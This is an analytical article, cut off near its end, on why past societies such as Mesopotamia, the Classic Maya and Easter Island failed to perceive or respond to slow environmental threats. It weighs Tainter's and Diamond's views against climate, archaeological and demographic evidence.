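# Historical societies that failed to perceive or act on slow-moving threats

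## Slow threats, collapse and what it means to fail

Archaeologists and historians have long argued over why some complex societies broke down. In one family of explanations, a danger grew slowly and the decision-makers did not foresee it, did not notice it, or noticed it and did nothing. The usual examples are environmental, such as irrigated fields that turned salty or forests that people cut down faster than the trees grew back. Two American scholars, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter and the geographer Jared Diamond, have shaped most of the debate, and they disagree even about whether such inaction is believable.

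Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, was skeptical of the claim that complex societies fell because a resource ran down. Such societies have central decision-making, channels of command, a steady flow of information and pooled resources, and much of this apparatus serves to even out shortages and bad harvests. Anyone who explains their collapse this way has to suppose that officials watched the trouble grow and did nothing, which Tainter called "a leap of faith at which we may rightly hesitate".

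Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, a lecture whose argument he later developed in *Collapse* (2005), replied that societies plainly had made such mistakes and that the interesting question was why. He made Tainter sound more absolute than Tainter had been. The passage Diamond read out joins sentences from two paragraphs in reverse order and omits the paragraph between them, where Tainter granted that some environmental damage may be more than a society can deal with. Tainter also asked which "structural, political, ideological, or economic factors" kept a society from responding properly, which is nearly Diamond's own question. Later, in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, Tainter (2006) accepted that rulers in ancient and medieval Mesopotamia probably had undermined the farming they lived on, and admitted that nobody could yet explain it. The two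 differ mainly in their starting points, since Tainter assumes that people respond to trouble unless the evidence shows otherwise, while Diamond starts with societies that collapsed and looks for the mistakes they made.

Some people concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) ask about these cases because they fear gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. This loss, too, might happen without any single event that forces a response, and past societies provide the only completed examples of how people dealt with such dangers.

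### Threat, collapse, decline, transformation

A slow-moving threat is a harm that builds over years or generations, with no single event that forces a response. The standard example is salt in the fields of southern Mesopotamia, where heavy irrigation raised the salty groundwater and damaged crops. Tainter gives average yields of 2,030 litres per hectare for the Early Dynastic period (about 2900 to 2300 BC), 1,134 litres under the Third Dynasty of Ur (about 2100 to 2000 BC) and 718 litres by 1700 BC. Between the middle of the Early Dynastic period and the Ur dynasty, about five and a half centuries, yields fell by an average of less than two litres per hectare a year, which no farmer could have distinguished from the normal variation between harvests. However, Marvin Powell, a specialist in Sumerian texts, has used those texts to question how much salt had to do with the Ur dynasty's fall.

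Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of an established level of social and political complexity, meaning the number of specialised roles, levels of administration and flows of information that a society maintains. The loss must happen within a few decades, and the level must have lasted more than a generation or two. Tainter therefore regards the break-up of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire-building, not a collapse. The palace societies of Greece did collapse by this definition, around 1200 BC. The archaeologist Guy Middleton (2012) points out in *Nothing Lasts Forever* that the palaces and the goods of their elites disappeared, but the Mycenaean people and their civilisation did not.

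Diamond's definition is wider because it includes a drastic fall in population even without a loss of complexity. The choice of definition determines which cases count. Diamond includes Norse Greenland, but Tainter excludes it because the settlers died or left and no simpler society replaced theirs. In what follows, "collapse" has Tainter's meaning and does not imply mass death.

Decline covers losses that are milder than this or take longer. In *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline*, Penny, Hall and colleagues (2019) examined physical traces of land use in the urban core of Angkor, the Khmer capital. They found that activity was already tapering off through the fourteenth century. The older account is that the city was ruined suddenly when a Thai army sacked it in 1431.

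Transformation is a change in a society's institutions and way of life that the society survives. When the Byzantine Empire lost its richest provinces in the seventh century, it made itself simpler and cheaper to run. Tainter thinks this may be the only time a large, complex society has done so systematically.

What counts as collapse depends partly on the scale being considered and on the observer's position. In *Complexities of Collapse*, Anderson (2020) distinguishes the collapse of a regime, which is routine in history, from that of a region, which is also common, and that of a whole civilisation with all its knowledge, which as far as anyone knows has never quite happened. Anderson suggests that in AD 600 a citizen of Constantinople would have laughed at the idea that Rome had collapsed, but one of the few people still living in hovels below the Colosseum would not have.

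Specialists have grown wary of dramatic accounts of collapse. Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying Collapse*, object that the word "collapse" often does little except dramatise old events and push the people involved into the background. Middleton (2024), in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, reports that apocalyptic stories have become less popular in the field. But Sharratt (2023), reviewing work on what came after collapses in the Americas, warns that heavy emphasis on continuity also hides how varied those periods were.

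### Four stages and a stricter test

Diamond sorts bad group decisions into four stages, though he admits the boundaries are fuzzy. A society may fail to anticipate a problem, as the Norse settlers of Iceland did when they treated light volcanic soils like the heavy clays of Norway. It may fail to perceive a problem that has already arrived, for instance because yearly fluctuations obscure the trend. It may perceive the problem but not try to solve it, often because the people in power profit from the way things are. Or it may try and fail, because the task is beyond its means or the effort comes too late. Failure is not inevitable, and Diamond lists societies that saw the danger of deforestation and managed their forests well, among them the Inca Empire, eighteenth-century Japan and the chiefdom of Tonga.

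The four stages are useful for sorting failures, but they cannot show that a society failed, because any society that ended badly will fit one of them. Diamond puts the first farmers on the Pacific island of Mangareva under failure to perceive, although he says they had no way of knowing that their crops were using up soil nutrients, which only modern chemistry can measure. He puts the people of Montana under failure to solve, although they spend heavily on fighting a weed with roots twenty feet deep that nobody can yet eliminate. Both cases are misfortunes, and they teach little about bad decisions.

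A charge of failing to respond needs more than a bad ending. The test used here comes from neither Diamond nor Tainter, and an outcome has to meet all five of its conditions:

1. The threat was real.
2. People could have known about it with the means of their time.
3. A remedy existed.
4. The remedy was worth its cost.
5. They did not take it.

Each condition looks easier to meet from a distance than it was at the time.

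Anyone who knows that a society fell can always find something that was getting worse beforehand, but it may not have been a real threat. Several writers have blamed the fall of Rome on deforestation. Tainter answers that Roman mints were burning tons of charcoal to the end, that builders fired millions of bricks for the city's walls in the 270s, and that forests were growing back in the late empire. If he is right, there was no timber crisis for the Romans to overlook. Middleton notes that societies that survived also show signs of decline. Historians can also read the same decades in opposite ways. The Western Zhou dynasty of China ended in military defeat in 771 BC. One historian he cites thinks a long weakening led to the defeat, while another thinks that the year would have felt much like the years before and after it.

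It is harder to tell whether people could have known. Mesopotamian farmers saw one harvest at a time, not the thousand-year record of yields available to modern readers. In *Perspectives on Diamond's Collapse* (2005), a set of scholars' responses to the book, Tainter adds that a decision usually brings its benefits at once and its environmental damage later, so the people making it often cannot see the connection. It also matters who knew. Under the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled Mesopotamia from the eighth century AD, peasants almost certainly noticed that their fields were failing. Tainter concludes that the news either did not reach the government or had no effect on it. These are different failures, and the surviving evidence does not show which occurred.

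A remedy existed only if people of the time could have used it, even if it seems obvious now that others have identified the cause. Greenland offers unusually good evidence, because the Inuit went on living there after the Norse had gone. The archaeologist Thomas McGovern concluded that the Norse could have survived by adopting Inuit ways. The evidence from Easter Island is less clear. Tainter reports that rats had gnawed every seed researchers had found of the island's extinct palm, so sparing the remaining trees might only have postponed the end of the forest.

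Hindsight distorts the question of cost most of all. Suppose a remedy costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and people at the time have good reason to put the chance of that loss at *p*. The remedy is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If a repair costs 10 measures of grain and would prevent a loss of 100 that seems to have a one-in-twenty chance of happening, the expected loss is 5 and it is sensible to decline the repair. If the loss then happens, a historian who knows that it did will in effect set *p* at 1, compare 100 with 10, and judge the decision foolish.

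The same calculation should include warnings that have not come true. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply, William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that British industry would outgrow its coal supply, and Paul Ehrlich argued in 1968 that overpopulation would bring disaster. Tainter writes that all three have so far been wrong. A society that acted on every serious warning would also have spent resources on these.

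Acting on a threat can also cost rulers more than it costs their society as a whole. Lower taxes might have saved Abbasid farming, but the caliphs needed the revenue for wars with Byzantium and a new capital at Samarra, which grew to stretch 35 kilometres along the Tigris. The test is based on costs and benefits to the whole society, so a refusal to act that suited its rulers can still be a failure.

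A bad outcome does not show that people failed to act. The Easter Islanders, whom Diamond presents as the plainest case of blindness, dug pits to shelter their crops, put up stone windbreaks and spread broken rock over the soil to hold moisture. Action is also weak evidence that a society handled a threat well. The Abbasid government responded to falling yields by demanding more from the peasants, which made the problem worse.

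### What the evidence can and cannot show

Physical evidence mostly helps establish whether a threat was real, and it can do that very well. Trees in dry country add thin rings in dry years, so their wood preserves a dated history of drought. In the same collection as Tainter, the climate scientists de Menocal and Cook describe a network of tree-ring records that covers 1,200 years of North American drought. The West was unusually dry for almost 400 years, from about AD 900 to 1300, with short wetter spells. The worst single years were probably no worse than 1934, in the middle of the Dust Bowl, but the Dust Bowl lasted less than a decade. De Menocal and Cook do not conclude that drought alone ended the societies that lived through such droughts, because the evidence for growing social strain beforehand is equally strong.

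Stalagmites can provide similar evidence in many places where trees lack clear yearly rings. They grow in layers from dripping water. Researchers date the layers by the decay of uranium, and the ratio of oxygen isotopes in each layer can track changes in rainfall. Ancient DNA from bones and teeth can show whether newcomers replaced a population and whether that population had fallen sharply, so researchers can use it to check stories of mass death.

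Accounts of collapse are often weakest on dating. Middleton cites work showing that some cultural changes in the southern Levant began before the climate shifts that were supposed to explain them. Dating methods can also make a city seem to have ended when it had not. In *Collapse and decline*, Raja and Sindbæk (2025) observe that archaeologists often base their chronologies on new construction, which makes it hard to see when people stayed but built nothing new. At Gerasa, in modern Jordan, people turned the Sanctuary of Artemis into workshops after it went out of use as a temple.

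None of this evidence directly records what people noticed. A thin tree ring shows that a year was dry, but not whether anyone at the time saw it as part of a trend. Anderson writes that excavated remains preserve fires and storms, but not arguments, planning meetings or foolish decisions. He suspects that this biases the whole field, and that environmental explanations are popular partly because traces of a drought are easier to find than traces of a quarrel among the elite.

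Written records come closest to showing what people noticed, and where they survive they can include harvests, tax demands and complaints. But each text contains only what its writer, usually someone close to power, had a reason to write down. According to Diamond, the Maya wrote about the conquests of kings and did not record droughts. The absence of droughts from the inscriptions is not evidence that Maya farmers failed to notice them.

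## Why a slow decline can go unforeseen and unnoticed

The first two of Diamond's stages, failure to anticipate and failure to perceive, concern what people know. He gives three causes for each, and some excuse the people involved much more than others. He uses the Maya to illustrate both failures, because he thinks they had forgotten earlier droughts and had trouble telling that their climate was becoming drier. Climate records published since he wrote make it possible to check both claims.

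### Problems that nobody expected

People may fail to anticipate a problem because they have never experienced anything like it. Diamond gives the example of forest fires in Montana. The settlers came from Europe and the eastern United States, where the climate is wet and fallen trees rot. In the dry West, dead wood collects on the forest floor, and frequent small fires keep it from building up too much. The settlers put fires out, as they would have at home. For nearly a century, the US Forest Service tried to put out every fire by ten o'clock on the morning after it was reported. Unburnt wood accumulated until some fires grew too big to stop.

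Inexperience explains why the Forest Service didn't foresee the problem when it began this policy, but not why the policy lasted so long. After a few decades, the agency had plenty of experience with western fires. It still didn't notice the problem, because every fire it put out looked like a success while fuel for a later fire slowly built up.

A society may also forget a threat it has already experienced. According to Diamond, Maya droughts came back every 208 years, and the Maya who faced a great drought around AD 800 could not remember the one of 592 and had no written record of it. He adds that modern societies can forget even though they have writing. Tucson, Arizona, went through a severe drought in the 1960s and its citizens swore to manage their water better, but within a decade or two they were building golf courses again. Tucson is an odd example of forgetting, since many residents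 who had lived through the drought were presumably still there. They probably remembered it but had stopped caring, and better records would not have changed that.

The remaining cause is false analogy, where people's experience misleads them, as it did Iceland's Norse settlers. Norwegian clay stays in place when farmers clear the vegetation, but Iceland's soil was volcanic ash deposited by the wind, and it blew away once the settlers cleared the forest for pasture. Diamond says that half of the topsoil ended up in the ocean within a few generations. The settlers were arguably worse off than people with no farming experience, who would have had no reason to feel safe. The first settlers could hardly be blamed for trusting what had worked in Norway, but their grandchildren did not have that excuse, because they had grown up in Iceland and could watch the soil blow away.

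Inexperience of any kind wears off as people live with a problem, so it best explains damage that is quick or impossible to undo. When a threat builds over centuries, failure to anticipate it can explain the early years, but the later ones need another explanation.

### Problems that arrive unnoticed

Some problems have causes that nobody at the time could see. Diamond explains that in Mangareva, Australia and parts of the American Southwest, rain had washed most of the nutrients out of the soil before anyone farmed there. The land looked fertile because the remaining nutrients were in the vegetation, which people removed when they cleared the land. They could still see their harvests failing, and people can often deal with an effect without understanding its cause. Farmers in the Maya lowlands have long used fire to clear their land, and they could learn that this helped their crops without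 knowing any chemistry. Braun, Breitenbach and colleagues (2023) note in *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* that burning the cut vegetation also supplies nutrients for the crop.

Distance can also keep decision-makers ignorant. When Diamond gave his lecture, the largest private landowner in Montana was a timber company headquartered in Seattle, and its executives might not have known that weeds were spreading across their forests. In such a case, somebody has noticed the problem, but the news does not reach anyone with the power to act. The same may have happened when the fields of Abbasid peasants were failing.

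Diamond thinks an even more common cause is a slow trend hidden by large swings from year to year. He connects this with "creeping normalcy", a term he takes from politicians. Because each year is only slightly worse than the last, people gradually lower their idea of what is normal, and it may take decades for anyone to realise how much better conditions used to be.

This description combines two mechanisms that can occur separately. The first is statistical. When harvests vary a great deal, even someone with a perfect memory could miss a small decline. The second is psychological and doesn't require any variation. If harvests fell by the same small amount every year, farmers might still miss the decline because their idea of a normal harvest had been falling too. From here on, "creeping normalcy" refers only to the psychological mechanism.

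Shifting baselines, a problem the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named in 1995, are similar but occur across generations. Each generation takes the state of the sea at the start of its working life as normal, and measures later losses from there. This can happen even when everyone's memory is accurate, because a fisherman of 20 never saw the fuller sea that a fisherman of 60 remembers. Both problems differ from plain ignorance, such as that of the first farmers on Mangareva, who had no baseline for soil nutrients. Old catch records would help the young fisherman, but no record the Mangarevans could have kept would have shown them what their soil lacked.

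Modern studies provide a fair amount of evidence for shifting baselines. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, judged their environment. Most of the people studied were farmers, fishers or others who lived off the land or sea. Of the 77 measures of perception in these studies, 64 pointed clearly one way or the other, and in 55 of those 64 the older people had the higher baseline or saw more change. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23) and weaker for climate (24 of 31). Some gaps were very large, as in an Italian study where the youngest fishers listed over 80 percent fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

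These results fit shifting baselines better than creeping normalcy. If everyone's standards had fallen along with conditions, the old would have had the same low standards as the young, and the studies would not have found such a difference between them. It seems that many people notice a decline within their own lifetime, and that their knowledge of it is lost when they die or nobody asks them.

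The review has weaknesses, most of which Soga and Gaston point out. They counted only the direction of each result and ignored its size and statistical significance. Old people may remember the past as better than it was, although nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. Fisheries researchers may not have published results that showed no effect of age. Every study questioned people of different ages at one point in time, so none followed a population over the years to see whether its baseline fell.

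### How long a trend can stay hidden

Suppose that the average harvest falls each year by 0.5 percent of its original level, and that individual harvests vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the original level. In about two years out of three, the harvest is within 20 percentage points of the falling average.

A farmer who compares this year's harvest with last year's will learn almost nothing about the decline. If harvests vary along the usual bell curve, the chance that this year's is the worse of the two is 50.7 percent. Comparing this year with 20 years ago is not much better. The average has fallen by 10 percent in that time, but an ordinary swing is 20 percent. Because both harvests are subject to these swings, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 28 percent, and there is still a 36 percent chance that this year's harvest is the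 larger.

Someone with a complete record could do better by fitting a straight line through all the harvests. Let *b* be the yearly fall, *σ* the standard deviation of the swings and *n* the number of years on record. The standard error of the fitted slope, which measures how far chance is likely to have pushed it from the true value, is roughly *σ* × √(12/*n*³). By a common rule, a trend counts as real when the slope is at least twice its standard error. Setting *b* equal to 2*σ* × √(12/*n*³) and solving for *n* gives

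*n* = 48^(1/3) × (*σ*/*b*)^(2/3) = 3.63 × (20/0.5)^(2/3) ≈ 42 years.

By then a fifth of the harvest is gone.

Even after 42 years, the chance of passing the test is only about one in two, because the fitted slope will sometimes be smaller than the true one and sometimes larger. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) dealt with the same problem in measurements of ozone and ultraviolet light in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, and asked for a 90 percent chance of passing. That requires a true slope 3.3 times its standard error instead of twice, which raises the wait to 59 years and the loss to 30 percent. With monthly measurements and the same trend and variation, the wait would be 26 years by their figures, but a farmer gets only one main harvest a year.

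A decline would probably be even harder to detect in real harvests, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and a run of bad years looks like a trend. By Weatherhead and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.5 between one year and the next would lengthen the time needed to detect the decline from 42 years to about 61. They also found that a sudden jump in the data, such as one caused by a change of instrument, can lengthen the wait by half or more. A new grain measure or a redrawn field boundary would presumably delay detection in a village's records in the same way.

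Salt reduced yields in southern Mesopotamia far more slowly than this, by about 0.08 percent of their starting level a year. If we assume that yields also varied by 20 percent, then under the simple rule, detecting the trend would take about 140 years of unbroken records.

A central government should have an advantage in detecting a slow decline. If it collected figures from 16 districts whose good and bad years were unrelated, the average would vary by only 5 percent and the half-percent decline would show up in 17 years instead of 42. This supports Tainter's view that complex societies are equipped to notice trouble. In practice, neighbouring districts share their weather, so the gain would be smaller. The government is also a distant manager that does not see the fields, so it would depend on officials to keep the figures, compare them over decades and report them honestly.

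These numbers describe how long it takes to establish a trend from harvest figures alone. Farmers also look at their soil and plants, and they do not need a scientist's standard of proof. When a precaution is easy and the possible loss is large, a suspicion is enough to justify it. The calculation is therefore a reason to excuse people for being unsure about a slow decline, but not for ignoring every sign of one.

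### Could the Maya have missed their droughts?

Diamond says that the Maya of Yucatán had difficulty seeing that their climate was gradually becoming drier. They could have had trouble seeing a drying trend that lasted for centuries and still have noticed the droughts within it.

He is probably right about the trend, at least for the southern part of the Maya region. Braun and colleagues analysed a stalagmite from Yok Balum Cave in southern Belize and found that the climate began to dry around AD 500 and was markedly dry between 600 and 800. Nobody lived long enough to compare the start of that change with its end, and yearly swings would have hidden it from anyone who relied on memory.

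The same stalagmite shows that the weather also became more erratic. Unusually wet or dry years were fairly rare between 550 and 700 and more frequent between 700 and 900. Braun and colleagues also compared the chemical pattern within each year's growth to those of other years, reasoning that farmers can plan for rains that follow a familiar pattern. They found that the rains became markedly less predictable between 700 and 800, though this result is less secure than the drying trend because the stalagmite's seasonal signal is faint before 1400. Farmers had to clear and burn their fields before the rains arrived, and late or failed rains put the crop at risk. They would certainly have noticed the larger swings, but those swings would also have made the trend harder to detect. In the example above, doubling them raises the wait from 42 years to 67.

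The most detailed evidence on individual droughts comes from the north. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, studied a stalagmite from Grutas Tzabnah, a cave so shallow that rainwater reaches it within about a month. The stalagmite grew by roughly a millimetre a year, so they could take about 12 samples from each yearly layer and tell wet seasons from dry ones. James explains in the University of Cambridge's *Stalagmites in Mexican caves reveal duration and severity of drought* that crops succeed or fail according to wet-season rain, which yearly averages can obscure. The record runs from 871 to 1021. Counting its layers gives the length of each drought almost exactly, and uranium dating places the record in the calendar to within about six years either way.

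James and colleagues defined an extreme drought as at least three consecutive years in which the chemical signal of the wet season was more than one standard deviation drier than average. They found eight, the longest of which lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942. No drought in the local historical records for 1500 to 1900 lasted more than ten. Sophie Warken, a specialist in cave records who was not involved in the study, praised its precision in the science magazine Eos, but wanted other chemical evidence and a longer record that would show whether these droughts were exceptional for the region. The droughts overlap with dry periods in another stalagmite from the same cave and in one from Belize, which gives the findings some support.

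Droughts like these would have been very hard to miss. James and colleagues cite an estimate that several years without normal rain would cut the number of edible plant species available by 89 percent, and that maize, beans and squash would all fall short. The stalagmite does not give rainfall in millimetres, so nobody can say how closely each of the eight droughts matched that description. But in colonial times, famines after droughts in the region killed an estimated 20 to 50 percent of the Maya population. In the Puuc hills, where the city of Uxmal stood, people had no permanent surface water within reach and drank from reservoirs and cisterns, so they could see when their water was running out.

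The cisterns are also evidence against the claim that the Maya had forgotten about drought, because people who store water on that scale expect the rain to fail sometimes. Eight extreme droughts in 150 years is one about every 19 years, so most adults would have lived through at least one. This record begins some 70 years after the drought that Diamond had in mind, but there is written evidence from the earlier period. *Ritual responses to drought* (Jobbová, Helmke and Bevan, 2018) discusses a text on a stingray spine from the burial urn of a priest at Comalcalco, in what is now the Mexican state of Tabasco. The text reads, "there was drought, there was famine", and its date is probably 783 but possibly 763. Old people in 800 could have remembered that drought, so they did not need to recall the one of 592 to know that the rain could fail.

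Diamond was wrong that Maya writing did not record droughts, although not by much. Jobbová and colleagues know of only two direct references to drought among thousands of texts from the period, and one of those is a prophecy. They argue that indirect references are more common. They searched the inscriptions for two royal rituals, one in which a ruler scatters small objects or drops from an open hand and one in which a pair of gods is bathed, and interpreted them as ceremonies for sowing and for calling rain. These became the two most frequently recorded rites of the ninth century, when wars and royal births appeared less often in inscriptions.

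The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker than the stingray spine. Specialists still disagree about whether the kings were scattering grain, water, incense or blood. Only three of the 19 bathing texts with secure dates are later than 800, though four carved scenes of the same ritual date from the ninth century. Many of the ceremonies fell on round dates in the Maya calendar, when kings would have held them whatever the weather. But if Jobbová and colleagues have read the rituals correctly, the Maya elite knew that the rains were at risk and responded by asking the gods for help. Villagers in Belize were still doing something similar in the 1930s, when they put a saint's statue out in the sun so that it would feel the heat.

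The droughts are therefore an example of response rather than perception, and the northern cities responded with very different results. Uxmal and Chichén Itzá were both within 100 kilometres of the cave. James and colleagues report that the known inscriptions at Uxmal date only from 895 to 907, a period that included two multi-year droughts and was soon followed by another. They also report that its political system seems to have ended around 950, shortly after the 13-year drought. The older part of Chichén Itzá declined during the same droughts, but a newer part flourished into the late 900s, when long droughts were fewer and further apart. It may have survived the droughts by trading for maize and collecting tribute from a large area. It declined in the early to mid-1000s, during an even longer dry period.

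These comparisons depend on dates that are still uncertain. An error of six years could move Uxmal's last inscription from a gap between droughts into the middle of one, and archaeologists disagree about when people lived at many of the sites. Some people may also have stayed after the inscriptions ended. James told the University of Cambridge that people at Chichén Itzá probably had more urgent concerns during a drought than building monuments. He also told Eos that drought may not have been the main cause of these changes, or a cause at all.

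Calling the outcome a failure requires showing that the Maya had a remedy and did not use it. Some communities did have one. In *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize*, Sánchez-Morales, Beach and colleagues (2026) describe a system of canals and raised fields that farmers used from about 100 BC to perhaps AD 1400, including the period when people abandoned towns on higher ground less than a kilometre away. The fields were close to the water table, which would have kept them moist in dry years. Wooden posts from a settlement beside the fields date mostly from the eleventh and twelfth centuries, so people were still building there after the towns had emptied. It is unknown whether any of them had come down from the hills to escape drought. The fields cover five square kilometres, with another eight square kilometres nearby, and Braun and colleagues cite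 an estimate of up to 11 million people in the Maya lowlands around 700. Wetland farming could save a community, but this system could have fed only a tiny fraction of that population.

The Maya also could not know how long a drought would last. An official at Uxmal in 933, four years into the longest one, might have remembered the three extreme droughts between 893 and 916. Each had ended within seven years, so it would have been reasonable to ration the stored water and wait for rain, but this drought lasted another nine years.

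## Easter Island and the story of the last tree

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is a volcanic island of 164 square kilometres in the south-eastern Pacific, about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest inhabited land. Polynesian settlers reached it in the thirteenth century. Their descendants, the Rapanui, built stone platforms called ahu and carved hundreds of giant statues called moai. Europeans who visited in the 1700s estimated its population at 1,500 to 3,000 and saw hardly any trees.

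*Easter's End* (Diamond, 1995), a magazine article written a decade before *Collapse*, explains the island's history by the loss of its trees. In his account, the settlers found a palm forest and cut it down to plant gardens, build canoes, and move their statues. Without large trees, they could no longer build seagoing canoes, the soil deteriorated, and there was no surplus food to support chiefs and priests. Warriors took power from the hereditary chiefs. By around 1700, the population had fallen to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size.

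Diamond's account of Easter Island is probably the best-known example of creeping normalcy. He asked what the islanders could have been thinking when they cut down the last palm, and answered that the forest shrank so gradually that nobody ever faced that decision. The change took generations, and only old people could have compared the forest with the one they knew as children. Trees became "fewer, smaller, and less important", and by the end people were clearing saplings that nobody valued.

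The story combines three claims: that people destroyed the forest, that they did not notice what they were doing, and that the loss of the forest brought down their society before Europeans arrived. Any of these could be true without the others.

### What destroyed the forest

Researchers agree that Easter Island's forest disappeared. Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) estimates that the island had 15 million palms before settlers arrived. Researchers disagree about how many the islanders cut or burned, and how much of the damage rats caused.

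The rats came with the settlers and ate palm nuts. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, modelled their growth on an island full of food and calculated that one pair could have become about 11 million in 47 years. The population would have had to double about every two years, which is not fast for rats. At that size, there would have been about three rats for every four palms.

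Their other main figure is harder to assess. In the model, losing 95 percent of the seeds was enough to stop the palms from regrowing. But a palm needs only one of its seeds to become a fruiting tree to replace itself. A palm that would have left 20 successors on an island without rats could still replace itself if rats ate 95 percent of its seeds. Whether the palms would have left that many depends on how long they lived and how much open ground their seedlings had, which is hard to determine because the species is extinct.

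Rats also do not kill grown palms, so with rats alone, an ageing forest would have stood until its trees died. Hunt and Lipo accept this and argue that rats and human clearing together destroyed the forest. This makes sense, because a palm that people fell early has fewer years to drop seeds. Binghamton University, where Lipo teaches, says in its account of the research that people played a part but rats may have played the greater one.

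Other researchers still give people the larger role in the deforestation. Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork, whom Hunt and Lipo name as critics, argued in 2010 that the rats' effect was negligible. They had excavated charred palm stumps, evidence that people cleared land with fire. Hunt and Lipo do not deny the burning. They wrote in *The Human Transformation of Rapa Nui* (2013) that it gave the island's poor soils a short-term supply of nutrients.

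Drought could also have killed trees or kept seedlings from growing. Stein, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, reconstructed past rainfall from leaf wax in the sediment of two craters, Rano Aroi and Rano Kao. Plants make this wax using hydrogen from rainwater, and rain from large storms contains less deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. At both sites, wax from after about 1550 contains markedly more deuterium, which suggests less rain from large storms. They estimate that the island received 600 to 800 millimetres less rain a year between 1550 and 1720 than between 1200 and 1550. It now gets about 1,100 millimetres a year.

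The size of this change is uncertain because, in modern measurements, annual rainfall explains only about a quarter of the variation in the rain's deuterium. The drying itself is more certain, since the two records agree and a third crater lake, Rano Raraku, has a gap in its sediment for the same period. People had been clearing palms around Rano Kao since about 1350, two centuries before the drought, so drought did not start the deforestation. The drought may have made it harder for palms to regrow around Rano Aroi, where they disappeared between about 1520 and 1620.

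People therefore caused the deforestation, partly by clearing land and partly by bringing rats. How much each contributed matters in judging whether the islanders failed. If Mieth and Bork are right, the islanders could have saved the palm by leaving some groves alone. If rats were eating nearly all the seeds, the islanders would also have had to control millions of rats, which it is hard to see how they could have done.

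### Whether the islanders noticed

Diamond had no direct evidence of what the islanders noticed. They left no contemporary account that anyone can read, so he had to infer their state of mind from the result.

The dates of the clearance partly support him. The palms around Rano Kao took about 450 years to disappear, so nobody saw more than a small part of the loss. But the palms around Rano Aroi disappeared in only about a century, and someone who was ten when the clearance began and lived to sixty would have seen half of it. A forest is also easier to track than a harvest, because a hillside cleared for gardens is still bare the next year.

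The islanders also had reasons to clear the land. Hunt and Lipo argue that the loss of the forest was a tragedy for the island's plants and animals but made farming more productive. If so, the farmers could have watched the forest disappear and been satisfied. This reading is more generous than the evidence requires, since burning only helps the soil for a while.

The farmers noticed that growing food was difficult. They spread stones over their fields, which helped hold moisture. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* that these rock gardens also stayed cooler by day and warmer at night, and that freshly broken rock supplied minerals that rain had washed out of the old volcanic soil. Carrying that many stones suggests that the farmers were paying attention to their crops, but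 it doesn't show that they blamed their difficulties on the missing trees.

Diamond himself offers another explanation in the same article. He supposes that carvers, officials and chiefs, whose positions depended on felling trees, would have overruled any islander who warned against it. This would be a refusal to act rather than a failure to perceive, since anyone who gave such a warning must have noticed the problem.

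The most serious loss was probably timber for canoes, because without it the islanders could not make long voyages. Nobody knows whether they foresaw this. They may have noticed the trees disappearing and thought gardens were worth more, but there is no direct evidence for this either.

### Whether the population crashed

Supporters of the collapse theory have put the peak population at about 15,000. If only 1,500 to 3,000 people were left when Europeans arrived, the island had lost 80 to 90 percent of its population.

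The case for such a large peak relied partly on the rock gardens. An earlier satellite survey had estimated that they covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, and other researchers used it to calculate that the island could have supported more than 16,000 people. Davis and colleagues, who include Hunt and Lipo, did a new survey with short-wave infrared images, which show differences in moisture and minerals more clearly. They trained a computer model on gardens they had identified on the ground, removed obvious mistakes by hand, and found only 0.76 square kilometres. The earlier survey had counted some roads and lava flows as gardens.

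Davis and colleagues calculated that sweet potatoes from these gardens could have fed about 2,000 people on average, and 3,900 at most, depending on the soil and how often farmers rested the land. They added another 50 percent for seafood and other crops and arrived at about 3,000, which matches what early European visitors reported.

This calculation seems to contain a mistake. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but Davis and colleagues used 760. With the correct area, the gardens would have fed about 200 people on average and 390 at most. Since many more people than that lived on the island, they must have got most of their food elsewhere, unless the survey missed most of the gardens. Either way, the area of the surviving gardens can't show how many people the island could feed. The survey does weaken the estimate of 16,000 people, which would require far more garden land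 than Davis and colleagues found.

Some specialists think the survey missed many gardens. Christopher Stevenson, an archaeologist who has studied the rock gardens for decades, believes it significantly underestimates both the gardens and the population, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Easter Island Did Not Collapse From Overuse of Resources After All*. Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* reports objections that the survey left out known gardens on the slopes of a large volcano and ignored other kinds of farming. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that modern building and ploughing have destroyed some gardens but doubt that the number was large.

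Ancient DNA provides a better test of whether there was a crash. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) reports the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Radiocarbon dates for 11 of them range from 1670 to 1950, but collectors took the remains from the island in the 1870s and 1930s, and these people probably lived before the disasters of the 1860s. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues assumed they were born around 1800.

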